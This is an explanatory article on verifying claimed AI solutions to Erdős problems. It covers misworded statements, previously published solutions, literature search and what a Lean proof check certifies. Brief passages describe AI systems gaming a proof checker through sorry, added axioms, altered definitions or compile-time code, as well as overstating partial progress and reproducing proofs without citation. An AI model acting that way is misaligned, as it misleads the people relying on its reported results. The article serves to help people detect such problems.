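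A few problem statements contained accidental errors, made either in copying the problem onto the site or, as with Problems 124 and 75, in Erdős's own papers.

### Problem 124: a missing condition

Problem 124 is about writing numbers as sums of powers. Choose some whole numbers *d*₁ < *d*₂ < … < *d*ᵣ, all at least 3, as bases, such that

1/(*d*₁ − 1) + 1/(*d*₂ − 1) + … + 1/(*d*ᵣ − 1) ≥ 1.

The bases 3, 4 and 7 only just qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The printed question was whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of powers of the bases, using each power of each base at most once. This wording allows a sum to include three separate 1s, since 3⁰ = 4⁰ = 7⁰ = 1.

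In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave this problem to Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, which proved in Lean that the answer is yes. Social media posts described the result as the solution to a problem that had been open for 30 years. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread on the Lean community's chat server, Nguyễn (2025) relayed a report that Aristotle had done it "all by itself" and asked whether the result was a big deal.

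The proof turned out to be short. It rests on a known result, Brown's criterion. Put the available terms in increasing order, allowing repeats. If the first term is 1 and each later term is at most one more than the sum of all the terms before it, every positive whole number is a sum of distinct terms. (A repeated value counts as several terms.)

To see why, suppose that the terms so far add up to *S* and can make every number from 0 to *S*. Adding a new term *t* to these sums makes every number from *t* to *t* + *S*. If *t* is at most *S* + 1, there is no gap between the old run and the new one, so the terms can now make everything from 0 to *S* + *t*. The same reasoning applies to the next term, and so on forever. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the first ten terms all pass:

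| Next term | Sum of earlier terms | Largest term the criterion allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 7 | 10 | 11 |
| 9 | 17 | 18 |
| 16 | 26 | 27 |
| 27 | 42 | 43 |
| 49 | 69 | 70 |

The general case takes only a little algebra. Let *x* be any term in the list. For each base *d*, the powers below *x* add up to (*y* − 1)/(*d* − 1), where *y* is the next power of *d*. Since *y* is at least *x*, each base contributes at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1). By the condition on the bases, these contributions total at least *x* − 1. So *x* is at most one more than the sum of the earlier terms, as the criterion requires.

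The original question, from Burr, Erdös and colleagues' *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers* (1996), is much harder. It allows only powers *dᵏ* and higher of each base *d*, for a fixed *k* ≥ 1, and requires that the bases have no common factor greater than 1. Erdős asked the question again in two problem collections published in 1997, the year after his death, but both omit the restriction to higher powers. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* states the two versions side by side in Lean.

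With *k* = 1, the three 1s disappear and the list for 3, 4 and 7 begins 3, 4, 7, 9, 16. Brown's criterion fails immediately because the first term is now 3. Below 25, no selection adds up to 1, 2, 5, 6, 8, 15, 17, 18, 21, 22 or 24. The later terms are still small enough to meet the criterion, but the argument behind it extends an unbroken run of sums, and these sums have gaps from the start. There are also gaps much further up, such as 581, and a proof must show that they eventually stop. Larger values of *k* remove more of the small terms. The condition on common factors also becomes necessary, because if every base were even, no sum could be odd.

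Google DeepMind lists the 1997 version as solved and the 1996 version as a conjecture, and credits the 1996 authors with a proof for bases 3, 4 and 7.

In Nguyễn's thread, Bloom confirmed that Aristotle had correctly answered a question Erdős had asked in print. But he judged the question to be of mathematics-competition difficulty, and said the proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder version. He proposed keeping the harder version open as Problem 124 and adding a remark that the easier one had been solved. Alexeev agreed that Aristotle had solved a version of the problem rather than the problem itself. The proof therefore went from being a full solution to a partial one, although nobody had found a fault in it.

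### Problem 75: a faithful copy of a faulty statement

Problem 75 was harder to catch, because the site had copied it accurately and the solution was not trivial. It concerns infinite graphs. A graph's chromatic number is the fewest colours needed to colour its points so that no two linked points share a colour. An independent set is a group of points with no links between them. The smallest infinite size, ℵ₀ (aleph-null), is the size of the set of all whole numbers, and the next is ℵ₁.

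The problem asks for a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁ whose finite subgraphs still contain large independent sets. For every ε > 0 and all large enough *n*, each subgraph with *n* vertices must contain an independent set of more than *n*^(1−ε) vertices.

Aletheia answered yes, using a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. The theorem gives graphs that need ℵ₁ colours although their finite parts need very few. In the graph Aletheia chose, any part with 65,536 points needs at most seven colours. At least a seventh of those points, or 9,363, therefore share a colour and form an independent set. The number of colours grows so slowly with *n* that the condition holds for every ε.

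Feng and colleagues then consulted outside experts and discovered that the intended problem also limits the whole graph to ℵ₁ points. Erdős left out this limit in one 1995 paper, and the site's wording matched that paper. He stated the problem correctly in another paper that year and in a 1982 paper with András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi. The theorem, as Aletheia quoted it, places no limit on the number of points, so the solution does not settle the intended question.

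A non-specialist could have found the discrepancy. Open-access mathematical research insights' *Problem #75*, a copy of Bloom's entry on another website, credits the conjecture to the 1982 paper. Anyone who compared the two wordings would have seen that one has an extra condition, even without knowing why it mattered.

Erdős had also suggested a stronger version, in which the independent set contains at least a fixed fraction of the *n* points. A different DeepMind model proposed a graph where the fraction is one quarter, and this part of its proof is easy to follow. Each point of the graph is a pair (*x*, *y*) with *x* before *y* in some ordering, and (*x*, *y*) is linked to (*y*, *z*). We toss a coin for every element and keep a pair if its first element came up heads and its second came up tails. Two linked pairs can't both be kept, because *y* would have to be tails in one and heads in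 the other. Each pair has a one in four chance of being kept, so *n*/4 are kept on average, and some set of tosses must keep at least that many.

The other part of the proof, that the whole graph needs ℵ₁ colours, contained an invalid step. Feng and colleagues repaired it by assuming the continuum hypothesis, which states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. The standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute this hypothesis, so the repaired proof shows only that such a graph exists if the hypothesis holds. A checker can look for such an assumption by comparing the first line of the theorem with the problem.

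The graph also has more than ℵ₁ points, so it would not have answered the intended question anyway. Feng and colleagues later found essentially the same argument in the 1982 paper. This is good evidence that its authors meant a different question, since they would hardly have called a question open if their own paper answered it.

### Signs of an unintended reading

A very short proof is the easiest sign to notice that a problem as written may not be the one Erdős meant. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, pointed to the length of Aristotle's proof in Nguyễn's thread and argued that most interesting problems are unlikely to have very short solutions. He cited a theorem of logic that some provable statements have only enormously long proofs. The logician James Hanson replied that the statements behind that theorem are artificial, and that nobody can rule out a three-page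 proof of even Fermat's Last Theorem. Hanson is right about the logic, but a short proof is still a good reason to reread the problem. Length alone doesn't settle the question, however. Aletheia answered the intended question in Problem 397 with a single formula, and its answer to Problem 75 missed the intended question despite relying on recent research.

A condition that the proof never uses is another reason to recheck the problem's wording, although whether a checker notices one can depend on which version they start from. The proof for Problem 124 uses the main condition in the 1997 version, that the fractions add up to at least 1. It doesn't need the bases to be different or to be at least 3, but a checker who looked only at that version could easily assume those limits were there for tidiness and might suspect nothing. A checker who started from the 1996 wording would notice that the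 proof never needs the condition on common factors. Some unused conditions are harmless. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the Lean statement that Aristotle received had an extra condition by mistake, and Aristotle's proof worked without it.

A proof that gives more than the problem asks for may also be a sign that the problem has been misread. The printed version of Problem 124 asks only about sufficiently large numbers, but Brown's criterion gives the result for every positive whole number. Someone who expected that answer would have had no reason to write "sufficiently large". This doesn't show that the reading is wrong, since mathematicians sometimes ask for less than is true, but it is easy to check whether a proof gives more than the problem asks for.

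Trying the smallest or emptiest case that the wording permits also helps. Problem 918 asks for a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁ in which every subgraph of a certain infinite size has chromatic number at most ℵ₀. Erdős once wrote "equal to ℵ₀" instead. No graph can satisfy that version, because a subgraph may keep the points and drop all the links, and then one colour is enough. According to Open-access mathematical research insights, which reproduces this entry too, a user of Bloom's site spotted the mistake, and the entry now follows the wording of an earlier paper by Erdős and Hajnal.

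A lack of discussion is weaker evidence. Bloom said he had not seriously tried Problem 124 himself and had just written it on the site and moved on. He described the two 1997 collections as reasonably obscure. An error in a problem's wording is likely to go unnoticed if nobody has worked on the problem. But many neglected problems are stated correctly, so a lack of discussion means only that a checker can't rely on others to have examined the wording.

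### Comparing the versions

A checker should start with the references in the problem's entry on Bloom's site, which show where Erdős posed it and whether he did so more than once. Quanta Magazine mentions that an institute in Hungary has scanned many of his papers. The checker should copy out each version in full, with any definitions from earlier in the paper, and mark every difference. The remarks below the problem or its discussion thread may already explain the differences. If they don't, the checker can ask an expert a question such as "Did Erdős mean to allow the zeroth powers?", which takes much less time to answer than a proof takes to check.

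A proof of a differently worded version still settles the intended problem if the intended statement follows from that version. For a disproof, the disproved version must instead follow from the intended statement. In Problem 26, a DeepMind agent disproved a weaker variant that another mathematician had posed. Adamczewski and Bloom count the original as resolved, since a statement cannot be true if something that follows from it is false. But proving the easy version of Problem 124 does not settle the hard one. A checker who is unsure which statement implies which can ask an expert or an AI system that one question and request a reason short enough to follow.

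The last thing to consider is which version Erdős would have found interesting. This takes some feeling for the subject, but the papers often provide clues. If a paper solves one version and then asks about another, the second presumably seemed to be the difficult one. If a reading makes half the wording unnecessary, it is probably not the intended one.

### Who decides what Erdős meant

The evidence about what Erdős meant is sometimes thin. Bloom thinks Erdős may have had the hard version of Problem 124 in mind in 1997 and miswritten it, but calls this pure speculation. Bloom also finds it strange that the 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument, and takes this as weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. If they had, Erdős may have meant the easier question as he printed it. The absence of the condition on common factors fits both accounts, because the easier question does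 not need it, but Erdős could also have dropped both conditions by accident.

A more serious objection than uncertainty is that if people may reword a problem after an AI system solves it, they can keep it open for as long as they like. Joseph Myers, a contributor to Mathlib, described the practice neutrally in Nguyễn's thread. He wrote that a literal statement may be much easier than the intended one, and that people can reformulate it to keep the idea while removing the easy argument.

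The objection is weak for Problems 124 and 75 because the harder wording was in print long before any AI system attempted them. It is stronger when the community has had to reconstruct the problem itself, as with Problem 728, which Tao describes as solved "in the spirit of the problem". A checker should therefore find out whether the supposedly intended version appears in an older paper or only in comments made after the solution.

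In practice, Bloom decides what Erdős meant, with help from people who comment on his site. When Erdős's wording is ambiguous, Bloom works out the most sensible version. Some entries in the list of 68 problems he chose for Epoch AI contained several possible questions, and he picked the one that best captured the "spirit" of the problem. Adamczewski and Bloom say this was usually, but not always, the hardest one. Because the list was meant to be difficult, this doesn't show that the hardest reading is normally the one Erdős intended.

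Some entries disclose how much interpretation they contain. The entry for Problem 1112, which Open-access mathematical research insights also reproduces, describes the problem as "a generous interpretation of a very ambiguous remark" in a book by Erdős and Ronald Graham, and suggests that "inspired by Erdős and Graham" might be a better label. A solution to such a problem may be good mathematics, but the claim that it answers a question Erdős asked is hard to defend.

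The figure of 50 out of 63 also depends on such judgements, and another group of mathematicians might have reached a slightly different total. Disagreements matter less when the record includes both versions and the status of each, as it does for Problem 124. An announcement can do the same by quoting the exact statement the solver proved.

Bloom regularly revises problem statements when someone finds a fault in them, including faults found while writing the problems in Lean. The wording on the site today may therefore differ from what a model received a few months ago. A checker needs the dated text from the original prompt, because a proof may correctly answer a statement that has since been revised.

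## Whether the problem was already solved

A valid answer to the question Erdős meant may still repeat a proof published decades ago. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced ten such old solutions as new. The correction showed a wide audience that a problem labeled "open" may already have been solved.

### The October 2025 announcement

According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, the episode began when the Columbia University mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney was browsing Bloom's site and thought Problem 339 looked too straightforward to be open. In the past he would have searched Google for a reference, but this time he gave the problem to ChatGPT, and its response was that a published solution existed. He then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, and they used GPT-5 to search for solutions to every problem the site listed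 as open.

Sellke wrote on social media that GPT-5 had located published solutions to ten problems the site listed as open, along with partial results for another eleven. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, repeated this in stronger words in a post quoted in eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*: "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Weil added that all of them had been open for decades.

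Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers that solved the problems, and "open" meant only that he did not know of such a paper. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the post embarrassing. Weil deleted it. He said he had misunderstood what Sellke wrote, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend only to be smacked down*. Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised. Bloom also praised the search itself, which he thought impressive enough without the exaggeration.

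The confusion came from the word "found", which can mean either that GPT-5 wrote a proof or that it located an existing one. The first thing to ask about any similar announcement is which of these happened.

A month later, Sawhney and Sellke described the work in a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, a report by Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025). They list published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved, and noteworthy partial results for ten more (the posts had said eleven). The site still had 685 open problems at the end of October, so a search of the whole list found complete solutions to roughly one problem in seventy. The references were generally accurate, and GPT-5 never falsely reported finding one, though it sometimes overstated partial progress.

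### Why old solutions stay hidden

Solving an obscure Erdős problem often attracts no attention. As Scientific American explains, the solution is rarely worth submitting to a journal, and later papers rarely cite it. Feng and colleagues add that mathematicians very seldom duplicate each other's work in this way, and suspect that it happens so often with AI solutions because many of them are too simple for anyone to have noticed if a person had found them. Earlier answers have turned up in some odd places:

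- **Problem 1089:** two mathematicians answered it in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked.
- **Problem 333:** the answer follows from a theorem that Erdős himself published with D. J. Newman in 1977, before he posed the question.
- **Problem 397:** a nearly identical question appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a user of an online forum called it "too easy".
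- **Problem 707:** Marshall Hall gave a counterexample in passing in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the problem.
- **Problem 1026:** an earlier solution came to light a day after the announcement of an AI-assisted one.

An earlier solution can also be hard to recognise because its author used different terms. Problem 515 concerns a function *f* that is smooth on the whole complex plane and is not a polynomial. Erdős asked whether some path running to infinity makes the integral of |*f*|^(−λ) finite for every λ > 0. A 1984 paper settles this but mentions neither Erdős nor his problem. It studies integrals of *e*^(−*F*) for a class of functions *F* called subharmonic. If *F* is λ times the logarithm of |*f*|, then *e*^(−*F*) equals |*f*|^(−λ). A web search for Erdős's integral would probably have missed the paper.

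The solution to Problem 1043 was easy to miss because it was in a brief comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper by Christian Pommerenke. Erdős and two co-authors had posed the problem in 1958 along with 15 others. Pommerenke's paper solved several of them, and even its published review overlooked this one. Most of the work for the solution was in an even earlier paper, in German. Titles don't always identify the problem either. Sawhney had spent time on Problem 490 as a graduate student before he found a 1976 solution called "On a problem of P. Erdős".

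### How to search

A search for an earlier solution starts with the problem's entry on Bloom's site and its discussion thread. Aletheia cited two papers as solving Problem 1105, which has two parts, and the entry already mentioned one of them, an unpublished manuscript. Searching by problem number won't find papers older than the site, because the numbers were created with it.

Next, the checker can ask an AI system to restate the problem as people in other fields would put it. Problem 1089 is to find how many points you need in *d*-dimensional space to guarantee at least *n* different distances between them. This is equivalent to finding the largest set of points with at most *n* − 1 different distances. The corners of a regular pentagon, for example, have only two, the side and the diagonal. Geometers call a set with at most *s* different distances an "*s*-distance set", and the 1981 paper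 belongs to the literature on these sets. Someone who searched only for Erdős's wording might never come across the term.

The proof itself supplies more search terms. A checker can ask which step is the key one, have it stated separately, and search for that statement. An earlier author may have proved the same lemma for another purpose without noticing that it also settles Erdős's question.

It is useful to check both the papers a solution cites and later papers that cite the one where Erdős posed the problem. Aletheia's solution to Problem 1089 cited a 1983 paper whose title ends in "II". The answer was in the earlier paper to which this was a sequel, so a checker could have found it just by looking up that paper. Searching later papers can take a lot of reading. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page collection with about 700 citations, and Bubeck and colleagues say that a person would need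 an extremely long time to sort through them. GPT-5 Pro found the right paper in one query, using a screenshot of the problem's page.

A more general theorem may also contain the answer as a special case. Problem 591 asks whether a particular infinite ordinal (a kind of number that describes infinite orderings) has a certain colouring property. In 2010 Rene Schipperus published a criterion for a family of ordinals, and Aletheia only had to check that the ordinal in Problem 591 met it. A theorem that covers only part of the problem does not settle it, although it may mean that less of the solution is new.

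#### Which tools to use

An ordinary chatbot with web access is a reasonable way to start. Sawhney and Sellke gave GPT-5 the problem's page, as a link or an image, and told it to search online for a full or partial solution even though the site listed the problem as open. It is better to search in a new conversation than in the one that produced the proof, and to ask for known results rather than another proof.

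Two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several wrong arguments, it gave an elegant proof of one half of the answer, and they worked out the other half themselves. They then learned that Noga Alon had published the full result nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's argument was identical to his. When somebody asked GPT-5 Pro in a fresh session whether it knew anything about the question, it named Alon's paper. This test took place after they had learned of the paper, but the prompt did not mention it.

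Specialised search engines compare theorems by meaning instead of by keyword. *Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) uses two of them in a system for checking novelty. TheoremSearch covers 9.2 million statements, mostly from the preprint server arXiv, which opened in 1991. Matlas covers 8.07 million from textbooks and from journals going back to 1826. Anyone can query both without an account. Porto tested the system on papers that their authors had withdrawn because the results were already known. The main limit was the indexes' coverage. The earlier results tended to date from before the preprint era and were often missing, so better matching of statements would not have found them. Many Erdős problems are from the same period, so their solutions may be missing too.

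#### Reading what the search finds

The checker should open every source. Aletheia correctly identified the manuscript that solves part of Problem 1105 but invented publication details for it. They should also check dates, because Porto found that a system without a date filter could count a paper as a duplicate of one that appeared after it, or even match a paper with itself.

Sometimes a short argument is needed to connect the old theorem with the problem. Problem 750 is to find an infinite graph that needs infinitely many colours, but in which every part with *m* points contains nearly *m*/2 points with no links between them. GPT-5 found a 1982 theorem about graphs where, after you discard a small fraction ε of the points in any such part, the rest split into two groups with no links inside either group. A non-specialist can follow the argument from there. The larger group contains at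 least half of the (1 − ε)*m* remaining points, which gives the partial result that Bubeck and colleagues report.

The connection was harder to confirm for Problem 515, because the logarithm of |*f*| falls to minus infinity wherever *f* is zero, and some definitions of "subharmonic" might exclude such functions. Sawhney and Sellke had to read the 1984 paper closely to confirm that its definition allows them. This is a good question to take to an expert because it is narrow and has a definite answer.

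Finally, the checker can post the claim and ask others to search. After Barreto posted about Problem 333, a user called KoishiChan supplied the 1977 reference, which Aletheia had already found. Barreto then asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully, and wrote that he had "fallen for this twice". Variety among the searchers seems to matter. *the-story-of-erdos-problem-1026* (Deleted User 968128, 2025) quotes Tao, who thought the work on Problem 1026 came together within 48 hours because of its "diverse set of people, literature, and tools". He thought that one or two mathematicians with simpler tools might have needed weeks or months.

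### How often AI searches succeed

Tao's wiki sorts AI contributions by their relation to the literature. Some solutions have no known comparable earlier result, some address problems that also have a published solution, and others build on published work. A separate category covers literature searches, in which the AI system looked for existing papers. Jiang and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to 20 October 2026, count about 80 entries in that category. The wiki also records failures, including Problems 333, 434 and 707, where an AI search missed a solution already in print. Nobody can calculate a success rate from this record, because unsuccessful searches often go unreported and some successful ones may have missed an even earlier source.

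The DeepMind study of 700 problems gives a rough idea of how often an AI system misses an existing solution. Aletheia, the system it tested, answered 13 problems as Erdős intended, and eight of these already had solutions. Aletheia supplied the published source for five of the eight. For the other three (Problems 397, 659 and 1089), it wrote its own solution, and people found the earlier work afterwards. The estimate is rough because eight cases are very few and the researchers had asked Aletheia to solve the problems, not to search for existing solutions.

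Yao, Wang and Zhang (*OpenFrontiers*, 2026) tested seven AI agents on 40 problems with known solutions from 2026. The agents had to submit a proof in Lean within three hours. No agent solved more than seven problems without web access. With access, the agents solved between one and 27, and in 167 of the 181 successful attempts the agent had opened a published solution. On Problem 152, all 28 attempts without live web access failed. Of the 14 attempts with it, 11 succeeded, each after the agent had opened the problem's page or its discussion thread, which links to a proof.

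Even the best agent failed on 13 problems whose solutions were online, and 34 of the 40 problems had public proofs in Lean. Some agents may have found a solution and failed to adapt it, and several gave up early, so the failures reflect more than search ability. They are still a good reason not to conclude that a problem is unsolved because one agent found no solution.

#### What audits of problem lists found

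Yao and colleagues compiled 12,151 problem records from 62 collections, including Bloom's. They labelled 46% "unassessed" because the original lists made no claim about the problems' current status. Even their "open" label means only that a source listed the problem as open on a given date. They individually checked the status of each problem in the smaller set they used for tests. When they reviewed an early 90-problem version, they removed one "newly solved" problem because its answer was already in the literature, and another because its solution had failed. Four problems they had marked open turned out to have solutions from 2026.

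This work is hard to automate. *Rebuilding a Field's Open-Problem Catalog from the Literature* (2026) describes a system that compared 1,150 open problems about databases and AI with eight papers each. The system reported 34 times that a paper refuted something, but none of those papers had disproved the open problem. Some did contradict a claim on the problem's page, a much weaker result. The paper concludes that a machine's judgment of a problem's status should count only as a proposal. These were not mathematical problems, but a checker can make the same mistake with an Erdős problem by asking an AI system only whether a paper "contradicts" the conjecture.

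### Finding, rediscovering and copying

An AI solution can resemble earlier work for several reasons, and how much credit the AI deserves depends on the reason. One is retrieval, in which the system finds and cites a paper that already answers the question, as Aletheia did for Problem 705 with a result from around 2000. Retrieval closes an entry on the site, but the mathematical credit belongs to the paper's author.

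A rediscovery is a solution that the system reached independently of the published one. Aletheia's answer to Problem 659 seems to be an example. The problem asks for a set of *n* points in which any four determine at least three different distances, but the whole set determines unusually few. Feng and colleagues later found essentially the same result in a 2014 blog post by Adam Sheffer. The post falls slightly short of a full solution because it does not rule out one of the six arrangements of four points that have only two distances. When an earlier source is incomplete, an announcement should describe what that source covers and what the new proof adds.

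Mathematicians often get new results by applying a known method to a new question, but this affects how much credit a solution deserves. Feng and colleagues count Aletheia's answer to Problem 652 as new, although it follows immediately from published theorems. Barreto, who helped obtain GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions to Problems 401, 728 and 729, stresses that they closely follow earlier human arguments, apparently by Carl Pomerance.

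Most troublingly, the system may reproduce a proof from its training data without naming the source. Feng and colleagues call this "subconscious plagiarism". Unlike in ordinary plagiarism, the person who posts the proof may not know that a source exists, as happened with Alon's result. *First Proof*, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems from their own unpublished work, found some blatant cases. According to Porto, several answers in its second round followed an earlier proof line by line and kept its terminology and notation without citing it.

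A non-specialist can check for copying by comparing the AI's proof with the earlier one. If the unusual symbols, the names of the lemmas and the order of the steps all match, copying is likely. Different notation is only weak evidence against copying, because a language model can easily rewrite a proof in other symbols.

#### What reasoning logs can show

Some developers keep a log of the text a model produced and the pages it opened while working on a problem. If those pages include the earlier solution, the result is retrieval, even if the final answer doesn't cite it. Feng and colleagues searched the logs from Problem 659 and confirmed that Aletheia had not opened Sheffer's post.

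But a log does not show what the model learned in training, which may have included the solution or a later paper that repeats it. In the log for Problem 1089, Aletheia never opened the 1981 paper that contains the answer, but it mentioned that paper's sequel many times. Feng and colleagues therefore classify the result as an independent rediscovery by their own definition, but also call it a very likely case of subconscious plagiarism. For one of the proofs related to Problem 75, they could not tell from the logs which it was.

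A log can show that a model used a source, but not that it worked independently. It is fair to write that the logs show no sign of the model opening the earlier paper, but almost nobody outside the developer, and perhaps nobody inside it, could know that the model had never seen the earlier proof.

### What an empty search is worth

The DeepMind team once counted nine of Aletheia's solutions as new. They cut the count to five, three of which solved only part of a problem, after privately consulting outside experts and searching the literature, which took longer than checking the proofs. Quanta Magazine reported four in August 2026, so the count may have fallen again. Feng and colleagues had warned that their figure was at best an upper limit. They think it highly plausible that people had already found all the remaining solutions too, but never published them because they seemed unimportant.

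A failed search makes an earlier solution less likely but doesn't rule one out. In the original count, eight of 13 problems had earlier solutions, so the odds that a similar problem has one are 8 to 5. Suppose a search finds an existing solution 80% of the time (an illustrative figure). If it finds nothing, the odds fall to 1.6 to 5, which still leaves a 24% chance that an earlier solution exists. A second, equally good search that also finds nothing would reduce this to 6%, but only if, as with AI reviewers, it tends to miss different things from the first.

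No amount of searching can completely rule out an earlier solution. It may be in a thesis, a private letter, or a paper that nobody has scanned. When Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, chose a problem for *First Proof*, he overlooked a partial proof on his own website, which people then found in a web archive.

Searches that find no solution are still worth recording. After October 2025, Bloom, Tao and others began posting them on the site. Bubeck and colleagues call such a post a "soft certificate" that the literature probably contains no solution. A post is more useful if it includes the date, tools and search terms, so that the next person can try something else.

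A careful announcement reports the result of the literature search without concluding that the solution is new. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), for example, says that the search had found no earlier solution at the time of writing, but that one may exist. *OpenProblemBench* (2026), a collection of 82 problems in mathematics and theoretical physics, likewise states that its literature review "did not identify a complete solution at the time of curation". *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) calls its claims of novelty provisional until specialists in the area have examined the literature more thoroughly.

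It also matters how thorough the search was. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), which looks for new mathematical tools in OpenAI's October release, discloses that for some entries the comparison relied partly on an AI model's existing knowledge, without a fresh search. A non-specialist announcing a result could write: "On 3 December we searched Bloom's site, TheoremSearch, Matlas and two chatbots for this statement and for the main lemma, and found no earlier solution. No specialist has yet checked the literature." The announcement can leave out the words "first" and "previously unsolved" until a specialist has checked.

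## What a proof assistant checks

Checking a formal proof has a definite end, unlike a literature search, which never quite finishes. Lean either accepts the proof or rejects it, and the result doesn't depend on how much number theory the user knows. Acceptance can still be worthless, usually for reasons that have little to do with mathematics, and a non-specialist can test for most of them.

### From statement to kernel

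The following is a complete Lean file. It proves that the sum of two even numbers is even.

```
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by rw [hk, hm, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

Everything before `:=` is the formal statement, and everything after it is the proof.

| Code | Meaning |
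|---|---|
| `theorem even_add_even` | Names the theorem, so that later proofs can cite it |
| `(a b : Nat)` | Let *a* and *b* be natural numbers (0, 1, 2, …) |
| `(ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k)` | Suppose *a* is twice some number *k*; call this assumption `ha` |
| `(hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m)` | Suppose the same of *b*; call this assumption `hb` |
| `∃ n, a + b = 2 * n` | Then *a* + *b* is twice some number *n* |
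| `:= by` | The statement ends here and the proof begins |
| `obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha` | Take the *k* from the first assumption, and call the equation *a* = 2*k* `hk` |
| `obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb` | Do the same for *b* |
| `exact ⟨k + m, …⟩` | Offer *k* + *m* as the number *n* |
| `by rw [hk, hm, Nat.mul_add]` | Replace *a* by 2*k* and *b* by 2*m*, then multiply out 2(*k* + *m*), so that both sides read 2*k* + 2*m* |

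The instructions after `by` are called tactics. Lean runs them to build a proof term, which is the whole proof spelled out in Lean's basic logical language. The kernel then checks this term.

It does so much as a compiler checks an ordinary program. In most programming languages every value has a type, such as "number" or "text", and the compiler rejects code that multiplies two pieces of text. In Lean, statements are types too, and a proof of a statement is a value of that type. The proof term here is a function that takes two numbers and evidence that each is even, and returns a pair: the number *k* + *m* and a proof that *a* + *b* is twice that number. The kernel works out the type of each piece until it reaches definitions, axioms and theorems it has already checked, such as `Nat.mul_add`. If the type of the whole matches the statement, the kernel accepts the proof. If the author had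 written *k* + *k* instead of *k* + *m*, the last step would have needed 2*k* + 2*m* to equal 2*k* + 2*k*, and Lean would have reported an error.

Tactics are complicated programs, and some contain bugs. But the kernel only checks finished terms, according to Lean's manual, so when a tactic goes wrong, the kernel normally rejects the term it produces. If an AI system's reasoning goes wrong, the kernel can reject the resulting term in the same way.

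This is why the reader doesn't need to follow an accepted proof. The first three lines of the example state the theorem, and they would mean the same however long the proof below them was. The reader still has to trust the definitions in the statement, the axioms, the kernel, and the computer that runs it. Most of the definitions usually come from Mathlib. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) puts the library at 2.5 million lines, with more than 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems that any proof can cite.

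### The three standard axioms

Every proof starts from something unproved. Lean has three standard axioms, which the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes as benign:

- `propext` allows Lean to treat two statements as the same if each implies the other. "*n* is even" and "*n* + 1 is odd" can then replace each other anywhere in a proof.
- `Quot.sound` allows a proof to merge objects that count as equivalent. On a clock face, for example, 1 and 13 become the same hour.
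- `Classical.choice` allows a proof to pick a member of any collection known not to be empty, without giving a rule for finding one. With its help Lean also derives the principle that every statement is either true or false.

Mathematicians use all of this routinely. Hales cites a 1997 paper by B. Werner that shows how to translate ordinary set theory into a logic like Lean's and, with some extra assumptions about very large infinite sets, a version of that logic back into set theory. Someone who accepts the usual foundations of mathematics therefore has little reason to distrust Lean's.

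### How an accepted proof can be worthless

Tao warned in February 2026 that a Lean "certificate" can be "unsatisfactory or even worthless" if an AI system wrote it without supervision from a Lean expert. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proofs, whose authors may make mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. An AI system can produce such a proof without intending harm. If its developers rewarded it for getting proofs accepted, it may have learned to do so by any method that works.

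The simplest defect is a gap. An author who has not yet proved a step can write `sorry` in its place, and Lean will show a warning and continue. Lean's editor shows blue double check marks beside a theorem that the kernel has accepted, but these appear even if the theorem relies on an earlier lemma whose proof is `sorry`. `sorry` uses an axiom called `sorryAx`, which, according to Lean's documentation, "can be used to prove anything", so a list of the theorem's axioms will reveal the gap.

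The same list shows any axiom the author added. If the added axiom amounts to the conjecture itself, the proof is empty. If it is a published theorem that Mathlib lacks, the proof shows that the answer follows, provided that theorem is true and the author copied it correctly. Such a result may be useful, but the announcement should call it conditional.

A changed definition does not show up in the list of axioms. Problem 364, the conjecture that three consecutive numbers are never all powerful, depends on what "powerful" means. Suppose a project's definition required every prime factor to divide the number at least three times instead of twice. Fewer numbers would qualify, so the theorem would be easier to prove, but its statement would look the same.

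A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean compiles it, and such a program can add a theorem that the kernel never examined. Running the finished proof through a kernel again, outside the environment that the file controlled, addresses this problem. Some proofs also rely on compiled code for the result of a long calculation, which matters for problems reduced to a huge finite computation. Lean lists an extra axiom for these proofs, `Lean.trustCompiler` or `Lean.ofReduceBool`. They may well be right, but an external checker cannot confirm them.

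### Comparator

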